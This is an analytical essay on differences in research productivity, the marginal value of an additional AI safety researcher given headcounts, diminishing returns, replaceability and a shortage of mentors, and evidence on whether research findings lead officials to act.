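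80,000 Hours describes the people in the study as maths professors, but only 22% of them earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point also raised the chance of earning one by about a percentage point, so some of the extra citations might reflect who chose to stay in mathematics rather than who was best at it. This does not seem to explain most of the link between points and citations, because the working paper found an almost equally strong link among those who had doctorates.

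Agarwal and Gaule also considered whether a high score could itself cause success, by making students more confident or helping them get into better schools, but they could not test this directly. A student who only wants to predict their own results can ignore the question, because the score predicts success either way. It matters more to a funder, because if high scores do cause success in these ways, giving confidence and good schooling to students with lower scores could help them too.

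It is unclear how far the result extends beyond mathematics. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which contestants must find quickly and alone. Mathematicians at least go on to solve similar problems. Biologists and economists also need to run experiments, collect data and manage other people, and mathematics contests test none of this.

### Luck and the stable factor

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists in a 2016 paper in *Science*, which Daniel and Todd describe at length. Most of the analysis covers more than 450,000 papers in the *Physical Review* journals. Its model has a simple form:

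citations to a paper = Q × luck

Each scientist has a Q value that stays the same throughout a career. Luck varies from paper to paper, and every scientist draws it from the same distribution. A scientist's total citations also depend on how many papers he or she writes.

The data ruled out a version of the model in which all scientists have the same Q. For a single paper, luck matters more than the author's Q. Over a whole career, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and differences in Q explain most of the variation in total citations. A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. Liu and colleagues later found that scientists have "hot streaks", in which their best papers come close together, but that these too begin at random times.

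Q is less unequal than total citations. The threshold for the top 1% is 2.9 times the median for Q and 7.5 times the median for total citations. The top 1% of scientists by Q hold 3.1% of the total, which is about the share of output that comes from the top 1% of mail carriers. Total citations are more unequal because they combine Q with luck and the number of papers. Daniel and Todd call Q heavy-tailed because it follows a log-normal curve, but they warn against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. By the measure they recommend, the top 1%'s share of the total, Q is barely heavy-tailed.

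Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from scientists' early papers and used it to predict their later success. Estimates from the first six years of publishing identified future Nobel prizewinners better than total citations did. The number of papers a scientist had published identified future prizewinners barely better than chance.

The estimate comes too late to help anyone choose a career, because the method counts citations ten years after publication. An estimate based on six years of work therefore takes 16 years. The predictions can also be far off. For scientists who eventually wrote more than 70 papers, a forecast based on their first 20 missed by more than two standard deviations about 40% of the time. A forecast with accurate margins of error would miss by that much about 5% of the time.

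Daniel and Todd found other predictors, but these are hard to apply to researchers. Psychologists have studied intelligence tests mostly in ordinary jobs, and two reviews of broadly the same data reported correlations of 0.51 and 0.22 between test scores and job performance. Test scores would account for about 26% of the variation in workers' performance by the higher estimate and about 5% by the lower.

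After the review, Daniel and Todd were "a little less confident" that predicted performance is often very unequal. They still guess that it is very unequal in complex work, and consider science the clearest case, but say they base this guess more on general impressions than on the studies they read.

Todd's summary for 80,000 Hours' readers, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), also warns that people often oversell these differences. Yet it suggests that moving from a field where one is at the 80th percentile to one where one is at the 90th or 95th could make expected output "several times higher". The figures in the full review do not support this. A scientist at the 80th percentile for career citations has 2.1 times the median, and one at the 90th has 3.1 times, or about 1.5 times as many as the scientist at the 80th. On the fitted curve, a scientist at the 95th has about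 twice as many as one at the 80th. These are actual results, which include luck, so predictions made in advance would differ less. Including people who published briefly and then left may widen the gaps, but the figures still suggest gains of 50% or 100% rather than several hundred per cent.

### Fame, early luck and people who left

Citations measure attention, and a slightly better paper can attract nearly all of it. If two teams solve the same problem, later authors may cite only the better-known solution, although the other would have worked almost as well. Several people raised this on the forum, and one asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for the scientist who gets 1,000 more citations when the next-best scientist's work may be nearly as good.

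Many citations are rhetorical and reflect little influence on the person citing, according to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. But fame may also make a paper more useful, because researchers who expect it to be good may read it more carefully.

Todd replied on the forum that unequal results can come from abilities that multiply together as well as from fame. Daniel added that altruists should care about a person's effect on the world, whether it comes from talent, resources or luck. His point holds for real effects, but citations are only a sign of them. If a famous paper draws citations away from an equally good rival, its author benefits without any gain to the world. Shockley's counts of papers and patents depend less on fame, but they measure quantity rather than value. The studies are therefore much better evidence of unequal recognition than of unequal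 contributions to society.

Early luck can have lasting effects. A student who happens to join a famous laboratory may get better training, a better first job and more attention for every later paper. Sociologists call this the *Matthew effect*, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Sinatra's evidence counts against the version in which success steadily builds on itself. Scientists' later papers should then do better than their early ones, but the most-cited paper can come at any time. But a lucky start that helped all of a scientist's papers equally would raise Q from the beginning and be indistinguishable from talent in the model.

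Daniel and Todd argue that accumulating advantage can make careers more predictable, since a modest early lead may grow into a large one. This gives someone who already has the lead a reason to expect success, but a weaker reason to think the world needs them in particular, because others might have done as well with the same start.

Most studies of whole careers also leave out people who left research. Sinatra and colleagues included only the 2,887 physicists who published over at least 20 years, wrote at least ten papers and never went more than five years without one. The results describe scientists who lasted, and a new doctoral student does not yet know whether they will. Including people who left early would make scientists look more unequal, because many of those who left published very little. But it would also make a beginner's career harder to predict, since people leave for reasons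 that early papers don't reveal, such as money, family or a bad supervisor.

The Olympiad study avoids this problem because it includes every contestant, whatever they did later. It also gives the lowest estimate of how much early talent predicts, though its contestants were unusually alike in ability.

### Who gets counted as promising

Critics of effective altruism often call this way of thinking elitist. If a few people do most of the good, it seems to follow that the movement should look for them where others already look, at the most famous universities. Shockley went much further and took up eugenics later in life, according to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post that traces those views to his 1957 paper. His politics were abhorrent, but his data could still be right, and they don't show that the differences are inherited. People can learn several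 of his eight abilities, such as writing adequately and responding well to criticism.

People who attended elite universities are more likely to reach powerful positions. Daniel and Todd note that more than half of UK cabinet ministers in one government study had been to Oxford or Cambridge. But this may partly be because the people who appoint others to such posts prefer candidates from those universities. If so, it does not show that the graduates do the work better.

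Agarwal and Gaule found direct evidence that opportunity matters as well as talent. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematical publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one from a top university. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that a contestant from a low-income country would need to score at least 13 points higher, more than a standard deviation, to make up the difference in citations.

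The study could not establish the cause of the gap. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the same score, seen the contest mainly as a way into university, needed better-paid work, or had worse universities nearby. Agarwal and Gaule doubt that extra training explains the gap, because richer countries presumably have better training camps and materials. They also found no sign that the contestants who had not become mathematicians had moved into other academic subjects or prominent jobs in industry.

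This gap is a serious problem for anyone who judges potential by publications or university, because someone from a poorer country may have a weaker record than an equally talented person from a richer one. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers look at their grades, their rank in graduate school and whether they have published in a top journal, all of which partly reflect opportunity. It also says that many people underestimate themselves, and that the AI researcher Chris Olah has no undergraduate degree. It considers trying research a better guide than any academic record, but that advice helps most if someone will pay for the attempt.

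The same evidence suggests a different use for money and effort, which is to help talented students from poorer countries become researchers. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries published at the same rate as those from rich ones, the whole group would produce about 10% more publications and receive 17% more citations. They propose fellowships for talented students, and say that top universities should encourage more applications from poorer countries. They did not estimate what this would cost, or how many other mathematicians might lose places.

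Their calculation covers only people who reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population, but they supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. In 2018, only 10% of contestants were women. No study of contestants can show how many equally able people never had the chance to compete.

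## What one more researcher adds

Research across the whole American economy seems to repay its cost several times over, but someone applying for one research post needs an estimate of what one more researcher adds. A new researcher joins the people already in the field and may take the post from someone else who would have done the work. AI safety is a good field for studying both effects because people in it have tried to count how many work there and have written a lot about the kinds of people they struggle to hire.

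### How many people there are

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were doing technical AI safety work in 2022, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536. It counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. Stephen McAleese also arrived at about 300 that year, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). One reader of his post tried to trace the 80,000 Hours figure and found only one source, a database called AI Watch.

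McAleese published a new count that September in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). He used an AI research tool to find AI safety organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. He found about 620 people at technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, compared with his earlier figures of 300 and 100. Much of the non-technical work is also research. Organisations he classed mainly as research groups employ 161 of the 489, while those he classed as advocacy groups employ 79.

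His count covers only people who work at organisations known for AI safety. An academic in the field told him that many other researchers do relevant work without using the label, and expected the true number to be much higher. Some entries, however, are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The technical list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

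The apparent doubling since 2022 is uncertain too. The new list gives each organisation a single headcount, so one that has grown appears at its present size from the year it began. The list also includes older organisations that the first count may have missed. Organisations founded by 2022 account for about 400 of the technical posts, which would mean growth of about half in three years. McAleese's fitted curve shows the number of technical staff growing by 21% a year, which would double it in under four years.

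*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) gives a newer, much larger but much rougher figure of "a few thousand researchers" in AI safety, without explaining where it comes from. Both figures could be right if most of these researchers work at universities and companies that McAleese left out.

### Why each addition tends to add less

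People usually do the most promising work first, so an extra researcher tends to add less as a field grows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how fast the value of extra work should fall.

He began with a single problem whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumed that people solve it once they have put in some total amount of work, and not before. Suppose an AI safety problem might need anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of having solved it after *z* researcher-years is then:

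chance of success = ln(*z* ÷ 100) ÷ ln(100,000 ÷ 100)

A thousand researcher-years give a one-in-three chance of success, and 10,000 give a two-in-three chance. Each doubling of the total adds about ten percentage points, so one extra year adds half as much after 2,000 researcher-years as after 1,000.

That calculation uses the odds from before anyone started work on the problem. If 1,000 researcher-years have already failed to solve it, the possibilities in which it was easier are ruled out, and the remaining ones become more likely. The next researcher-year then has a 0.022% chance of success. After 2,000 researcher-years the chance is 0.013%, a fall of about 40% rather than 50%.

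A field with many separate problems can behave similarly. For example, five equally valuable problems might need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 researcher-years. If people take the easiest first, 7 researcher-years solve three problems, 15 solve four and 31 solve all five. Each further success takes roughly as much work as all the earlier ones together. Cotton-Barratt calls this the *law of logarithmic returns*, and says it is a law only in the sense that Moore's law is, as a good first approximation.

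His law predicts that a field will progress at a constant rate if its resources grow exponentially. He points out that approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed roughly a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, though there may be other reasons for that. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries.

These examples fit the law, but the theory behind it adds less independent support than it seems to. It assumes that problems range from very easy to very hard, and diminishing returns follow almost directly from that assumption. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that the usual story about low-hanging fruit largely "assumes the conclusion". If all problems in a field were about equally hard, twice as much work would solve twice as many.

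Applied to the number of people in a field, the rule is:

value of the field's work = *k* × ln(number of researchers)

Here *k* is a constant that reflects the field's importance. One more person adds about *k* ÷ 300 to a field of 300 people and half as much, *k* ÷ 600, to a field of 600. The table applies the rule to the different headcounts for technical AI safety, taking "a few thousand" to mean 3,000.

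| Researchers in the field | Source of the number | Value of one more, compared with a field of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | Low end of 80,000 Hours' range for 2022 | 3.9 times |
| 300 | Its central estimate | the same |
| 536 | High end of its range | 0.56 times |
| 620 | McAleese's count for 2025 | 0.48 times |
| 3,000 | One reading of Topaz and colleagues, 2026 | 0.10 times |

The estimated value of one more researcher varies sevenfold across the range for 2022 alone. The last row covers a broader group of people than the others, so it would be wrong to conclude that a new researcher's value has fallen by 90% since 2022. But anyone who chose the field because it had only 300 people should check whether that is still roughly true.

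The table also simplifies the law by using the number of people in a field this year instead of all the work the field has ever received. The two rise in proportion only while the field grows at a steady rate. If AI safety stopped growing at 600 people, the total work would keep rising, and each year of work would still add less than the last. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it will be almost seven times as large in ten years. A researcher who stayed equally good would then add about 15% as much per year as at the start, though most people get better at research over ten years.

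### When the rule fails

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic rule predicts early in a field's life and lower towards the end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. If AI safety is still a young field, a new researcher adds 71% as much at 600 people as at 300, instead of half as much. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, so this is only weak evidence that the logarithmic rule may underestimate what a new researcher adds to AI safety.

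A very small field may even have increasing returns. Its first few researchers have nobody to check their results, train their students or share software with them, so the tenth person can make the other nine more productive. The logarithmic rule gives the first people in a field the highest value, which can't be right if they need colleagues before they can achieve much.

A new line of research can also restart the process. McAleese's table lists about 122 people in groups classed under interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. It lists 11 in groups classed under AI control, which tries to stop systems from doing harm even if they are unsafe. If the two were separate fields of equal importance, one more person would add 11 times as much to control. The categories are too crude to support that number, since all 40 of the Anthropic staff on the list count as interpretability.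 A line of research may also be small because most people who looked at it thought it wouldn't work. Even so, the number of people working on a specific question is more useful for comparing research jobs than the size of AI safety as a whole.

The rule does not apply to work that people already know how to do. Cotton-Barratt contrasts research with tasks such as giving every child a laptop, where the cost is large but fairly easy to estimate. Some AI safety work is similar. If a team has a reliable test for a dangerous capability, running it on ten new models takes perhaps ten times as much work as running it on one, and the tenth run may be as useful as the first.

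### Would someone else have done the work?

The rule gives the value of a larger field, but a person who takes a job may not make the field larger. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.

An extra researcher adds less than the average value of research, partly because other people would do the work later. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average would be the right measure only if research left undone now could never be done. Under his law, an extra year of work puts a field slightly ahead of where it would have been, but half of that lead is gone by the time the field's total work has doubled. The extra researcher mostly helps the field make progress sooner, as with a discovery that someone else would have made later.

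In its early years, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to argue for earning to give. If a charity has a good second-choice candidate, the person who takes the job adds only the difference between what the two would achieve, so charity work looked much less valuable than it first seemed. But the person who would otherwise have taken a job in finance probably wouldn't have given the salary away, so nearly all of an altruistic banker's donations are extra.

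In the mid-2010s the charity retreated from this position in an article called *Replaceability isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. The early argument had left out the useful work that the second-choice candidate may do in another job. Good candidates can also lead an organisation to hire more people than it had planned, and for some jobs the next-best person is much worse or there is no suitable replacement.

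Suppose Ana beats Ben to a research post and would produce 10% more than he would. If Ben leaves the field, the field gains a tenth of a researcher. If he instead takes a post at a second organisation that would have gone to Chloe, the gain also depends on what Chloe does, and so on down the chain. If someone in the chain fills a post that would have stayed empty, the field gains a whole researcher. If the number of posts is fixed, someone at the end of the chain has to leave the field, and the gain is the sum of the differences in output between each person and the one they displaced. So the value of being hired depends less on how good the second-choice candidate is than on whether posts or people are in short supply.

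Economists have studied how replaceable scientists are by looking at what happens when famous researchers die unexpectedly. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. If colleagues could easily have replaced the star, the collaborators' output should have recovered. The loss was greatest among people who worked on similar ideas, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas and not merely a useful contact.

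A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at what happened to such scientists' fields after they died. Their collaborators published less in those fields, but people who had never worked with them published noticeably more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader who was still alive.

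The two studies suggest that a star is harder to replace for close colleagues than for the field, which may even benefit from new ideas. They also show that a researcher affects a field through more than their own papers, since a leading scientist can help some people and discourage others. They are less informative about newcomers, because losing a star is very different from gaining a beginner. If anything, they suggest that newcomers add most where they bring ideas that established researchers don't have.

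### Why employers reject good applicants

People who hire for AI safety often say they cannot find enough talent, while applicants often report repeated rejections. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, a 2026 post by Roman, says organisations may get 300 to 500 applicants for a position and turn away many who are about as capable as the person they hire. The 80,000 Hours review of technical safety research lists a "strong need for skilled researchers" among the field's attractions and the difficulty of getting a job among its drawbacks. It attributes the difficulty to a shortage of managers.

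The best evidence for this explanation comes from MATS Research, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025 one of its staff, John Teichman, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that many talented junior people were entering the field but that technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

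Both complaints can be true at once. Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, and 400 people apply for the 15 junior posts. If 60 of them would do the job well, the organisation has to reject at least 45 good applicants. It is also short of talent, because a sixth senior researcher would let it hire three of those 45. One more good junior applicant adds only their improvement over the person who would otherwise have been hired, which may be close to nothing. One more senior researcher adds their own work and that of three juniors, but only if they are new to the field. One who moves from another AI safety organisation leaves juniors there without a supervisor.

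The logarithmic rule doesn't account for this because it treats all researchers as interchangeable. A headcount of 600 doesn't show whether the field needs another researcher who requires supervision or one who can provide it.

The shortage also affects how employers choose. They told MATS Research that they trust direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they know, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Academic references are little help because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. If employers find it hard to judge someone after three months, a rejection based on a written application is weak evidence that the applicant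 would be a poor researcher. Relying on recommendations also gives people who already know someone in the field an advantage unrelated to how good their research would be.

A shortage of supervisors didn't limit every employer. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts. AI companies mostly used their existing engineers to fill jobs building safety measures into their products. For governance work, employers mainly wanted people who had learned how government operates by working in it, and a supervisor at a research organisation can't easily teach that.

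The interviews are limited as evidence. Teichman calls his findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and few of his interviewees worked in governance. MATS trains junior researchers for these employers and asks for donations, so it has an interest in how people understand the shortage. When a reader asked whether the predictions in its similar 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked.

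Most current demand is for what MATS calls "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expect people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work. Every organisation also needs some beginners if it is to have senior researchers later. A junior researcher who becomes a good supervisor in five years may add much more then than at first, but the applicant who came second might have done the same if hired.

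### How many people are in training

Training programmes have grown faster than the number of people who can supervise their graduates. Topaz and colleagues count about 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They count seven programmes for everything else, including journalism, entrepreneurship and government policy, with about 300 participants. The figure for research fellowships is partly a projection from data up to late 2024, and some of it is based on private information.

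Those 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are three to four times as many as the technical staff in McAleese's count. If that field grows by 21% a year, it creates about 130 posts annually, or one for every 15 to 19 fellows. If the field instead has 3,000 researchers, the same growth rate creates about 630 posts, or one for every three or four fellows.

Neither ratio gives a fellow's chance of getting a job. The programmes include policy fellowships, whose graduates may not want technical work. Some fellows are still students, and one person can complete several programmes. Staff also leave and need replacing. Topaz and colleagues say that research fellowships have a strong record of placing people in AI safety jobs, which suggests either that the field is much larger than McAleese's list or that the record comes mostly from earlier, smaller groups of fellows. But if supervisors are as scarce as employers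 say, a programme that trains another hundred beginners will add far fewer than a hundred researchers.

This concentration on research may also waste other kinds of ability. Someone who narrowly misses a place on a research fellowship might be exceptionally good at running an organisation, but has few programmes to enter. A successful fellow may later become a manager and rely on their second-best skill. Those selected can also come to see research as the normal way to help, and pass that view on to the people they advise.

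Some people who hire for technical teams reply that they can teach a good researcher to manage people, but can't teach a manager enough machine learning to choose between research projects. That is a good reason to recruit research managers from among researchers, though a much weaker reason to expect researchers to run an organisation's finances or conferences.

### Managers, operations staff and founders

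People can increase the amount of good research without doing it themselves. *Research management*, a short review by 80,000 Hours, says that research managers can multiply the impact of researchers by choosing between projects, coordinating work, raising money and communicating the results. The charity describes the review as based on a shallow investigation.

The size of this effect depends on what the manager changes. A manager who makes eight researchers 15% more productive adds the equivalent of 1.2 researchers, about the same as if they had done research instead. One who takes over enough supervision for the organisation to hire three more good juniors adds three researchers. One who mainly creates meetings and reports could reduce the organisation's research output. The review gives no evidence about which of these is typical.

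A good manager may also be harder to replace than a good researcher. According to Topaz and colleagues, organisations often get dozens of qualified applicants for research posts. For other posts they may get hundreds of applications, but only up to five from people who meet the main requirements. If these numbers are right, a non-research post is more likely to have no second-choice candidate, or one much worse than the first.

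Their evidence is mostly their own hiring experience, anecdotes from other organisations and conversations with about 30 senior people. They also used the post to announce a new programme for such staff, with places for 15 to 30 people, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They claim only that organisations find generalists harder to hire than researchers, not that a generalist does more good. But they suspect that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%.

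Part of the shortage comes from what employers ask for. Topaz and colleagues divide operations work into two kinds. For finance, law and human resources, organisations can usually hire experienced professionals who know little about AI safety. For work such as running a training programme, they want people who already know the field well and share its aims, and few outsiders do. Employers disagree about how long a capable outsider would need to learn the field. If it takes weeks, they could end much of the shortage by training outsiders, but if it takes years, people who already know both operations and AI safety are very valuable.

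The shortage may not last in either case. A few hundred people do this work, according to the same source, so a programme that produced even 50 good candidates a year would noticeably reduce the shortage. Someone who trains for an operations career because operations staff are scarce in 2026 faces the same risk as someone who chose technical research because there were only 300 researchers in 2022.

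Founders can add the most, because a new organisation creates jobs. If it hires good people who would otherwise have left AI safety, most of their work is a gain to the field, but if they come from similar organisations, the gain is only what they achieve beyond what they were already doing. The new organisation also needs senior researchers to supervise its staff, and they are easiest to find at existing organisations, which already have too few.

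## Whether research findings change decisions

A research finding has no effect until it leads someone to act differently, so a new researcher can fill a gap with good work and still help nobody. The person who acts may be another researcher, but in AI safety and policy it is usually an official, a legislator or someone at a company.

### Four steps from a finding to a benefit

For a research finding to improve a decision, it has to be right. It also has to bear on a choice that somebody faces, so that a different result would have favoured a different option. It then has to reach whoever makes that choice, in time and in a form they can use, and that person has to act on it.

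Suppose each step has a 70% chance of success if the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the odds fall:

chance of a benefit = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The project fails about three times in four, even though each of its four steps is likely to succeed. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the project would succeed 66% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, it would succeed 6% of the time.

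Improving the least likely step helps most. If the first three steps keep their 70% chances but there is only a 10% chance that anyone acts, the chance that all four succeed is 3.4%. If the finding were certain to be right, this would rise to 4.9%. Raising the chance of action from 10% to 30% would instead bring it to about 10%. More research mostly improves the first step, though a researcher who worries that a project will have no effect may be tempted to do more of it.

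If three governments could each use a finding and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 42% rather than 24%. The calculation suits individual projects, because their supporters usually describe what the project will achieve if everything works. Applying it to Jones and Summers's estimate of the average return on research would be a mistake, because their method already includes the cost of research that nobody used.

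### What American cities did with their own experiments

Governments rarely track which findings they use. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) found out for 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The cities worked between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. Each trial tested small changes to a letter, email or other message. One city, for example, sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

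These trials should have been unusually easy to act on. City staff helped design them, the changes were cheap, and lawyers and politicians had already had a chance to object. The Behavioural Insights Team gave each city a short report in plain language. The first three steps were therefore mostly complete, but each city still had to act on the results.

Starting in 2021, the economists spent a year asking every department what it had done since. Cities had adopted the tested change in 20 of 73 cases, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that had no effect or a harmful effect, and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit.

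What mattered far more was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial.

| Type of trial | Changes adopted |
|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Message was new | 6 of 52 (12%) |

The 118 people who tried to predict the results, most of them researchers, expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. Cities even dropped two new messages that had improved results by more than 20 points.

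DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause of the gap is inertia. A department that already sends a letter only has to change the words, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for sending it every year. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they generally sent nothing at all. They found that the gap was about the same for emails as for letters, so the cost of paper and postage can't explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it doesn't simply reflect better-run cities. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the work a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

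In these cities, whether a change was adopted depended largely on routine, though evidence probably still influenced which change was adopted. In six cases a city had tested several versions and adopted one, and in five of those it chose the most effective. Cities also adopted 38% of the changes with effects in the top third, compared with 17% in the bottom third, though with only 73 trials that difference could be due to chance. Cities didn't choose at random which messages were new, so some unmeasured difference may explain part of the large gap in adoption between new and existing messages.

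If cities had adopted every effective change, they would have improved the results they cared about by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but they gained only about a third of that.

Adoption isn't always so low. Among the earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list, one found that 24% of 41 development projects with American government grants later reached more than a million people. Another found that China's central government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. These studies define success differently, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

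### Telling Brazilian mayors about research

The American cities already had the evidence, but in Brazil, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when politicians receive evidence they may not have seen. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session. A local instructor presented trials showing that sending taxpayers reminder letters increases payment, and handed out a short written summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

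Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them. About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

This is good evidence that information can change policy, though the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with effects from roughly zero to an increase of 20 points. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended, and most did not, so inviting 100 mayors would lead about four more municipalities to use the letters. That may still be an excellent result for a 45-minute talk, even though the talk didn't change what most attending mayors did.

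Hjort and colleagues also can't be sure that the evidence itself persuaded anyone. The mayors may have acted because they learned that reminder letters existed, or might have followed the same advice without any studies behind it. A separate experiment suggests that officials do care about evidence. It let 764 local officials give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of research on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for large studies than for small ones. About three quarters changed their beliefs after seeing the results.

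The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Some mayors in Brazil acted on the research once they heard about it. The American departments already knew their results, so something else must have stopped those that didn't act on them. Routine may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the evidence was more persuasive in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, although they say another model could also explain the pattern.

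Both studies concern cheap letters that few people would oppose. An AI company considering delaying a product, or a government considering regulating one, has much more to lose. A good study is probably less likely to be decisive in those cases, although leaders may at least pay attention to it.

### The complaint that research is too fundamental

Some effective altruists think their movement neglects the steps that come after research. In *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a member who works on policy in the UK Parliament complains that people who want to improve the long-run future nearly always do it through research. The member says many of the rest gather money or credentials and wait for the researchers to tell them what to do.

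Another critic on the movement's forum distinguishes fundamental research, which improves how people think about a problem or choose between problems, from action-guiding research, which compares the available options and produces a proposal. The critic thinks the movement should shift money and people towards action-guiding research and towards making sure decision makers see the results. Researchers enjoy abstract questions, and the movement admires work that seems clever. Because it takes so long to learn whether research has helped, people can easily persuade themselves that the most interesting project is also the most useful. The critic's main example is AI governance. Funders had spent a good deal on it before ChatGPT appeared, yet few if any proposals were ready for a government to use.

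One of three replies the critic considers is that nobody yet knows enough to recommend anything, so fundamental work has to come first. The critic accepts this in some fields but points out that a longer route to impact is less likely to succeed. In the invented example, adding two steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would cut the chance of a benefit from 24% to 12%, so the benefit would have to be twice as large to compensate.

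Another reply is that fundamental questions are more neglected, and that answering them may do more good than competing for politicians' attention. The critic answers that useful action-guiding research is also scarce in many areas. Both could be true, since one field may lack fundamental research while another lacks practical research. Someone choosing a project needs to know how neglected the particular question is.

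The critic is most sympathetic to the third reply, that fundamental work may matter later. When a subject suddenly becomes important, officials call on the people who already understand it, so researchers have a reason to prefer subjects that are likely to become mainstream. The history of computing gives the reply stronger support, because Turing's 1936 paper became fundamental to the field but would have failed almost any test of whether a decision maker was likely to act on it soon.

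Readers of the post objected that it named no organisations or projects, which makes its complaint hard to test. One reader, who works in AI governance, disputed the ChatGPT example, arguing that governments already regulated AI to some extent and that a workable policy depends on too many local details to be ready in advance. But the same reader agreed that good research often has no effect. Practically none of the decision makers this reader had met read academic papers. They relied on staff, consultants and newsletters instead. The reader's university had once paid for a trip to present a poster at a 35-person conference, then refused to pay for a presentation to government officials because it was not an academic event.

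### Researchers disagree about what their work is worth

If researchers could reliably judge the value of finished work, funders could move money away from projects that nobody uses. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere tested how well researchers agree on these judgments. He asked six respected effective altruism researchers to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that displayed two works at a time and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each spent an hour or two on the comparisons.

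The respondents ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much the works differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's answers implied that the best work was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's implied a ratio of about 4 trillion.

Individuals' own estimates were also inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring works implied that one was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

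Some of this reflects the method. Sempere reports that participants were unsure what "value" meant, and one of them, Linch Zhang, said he had little idea what a piece of research had achieved unless he thought about it deeply. Much depends on whether the research changed a particular decision or led particular people into the field. Leech defended very large ratios by multiplying several factors, each of them a guess. For example, if a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, covers a subject 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new points, the book is 100 billion times as valuable.

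In a later exercise, participants compared nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. They gave their estimates as ranges, but the ranges one person reached by two different methods often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the participants mostly agreed. They may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure.

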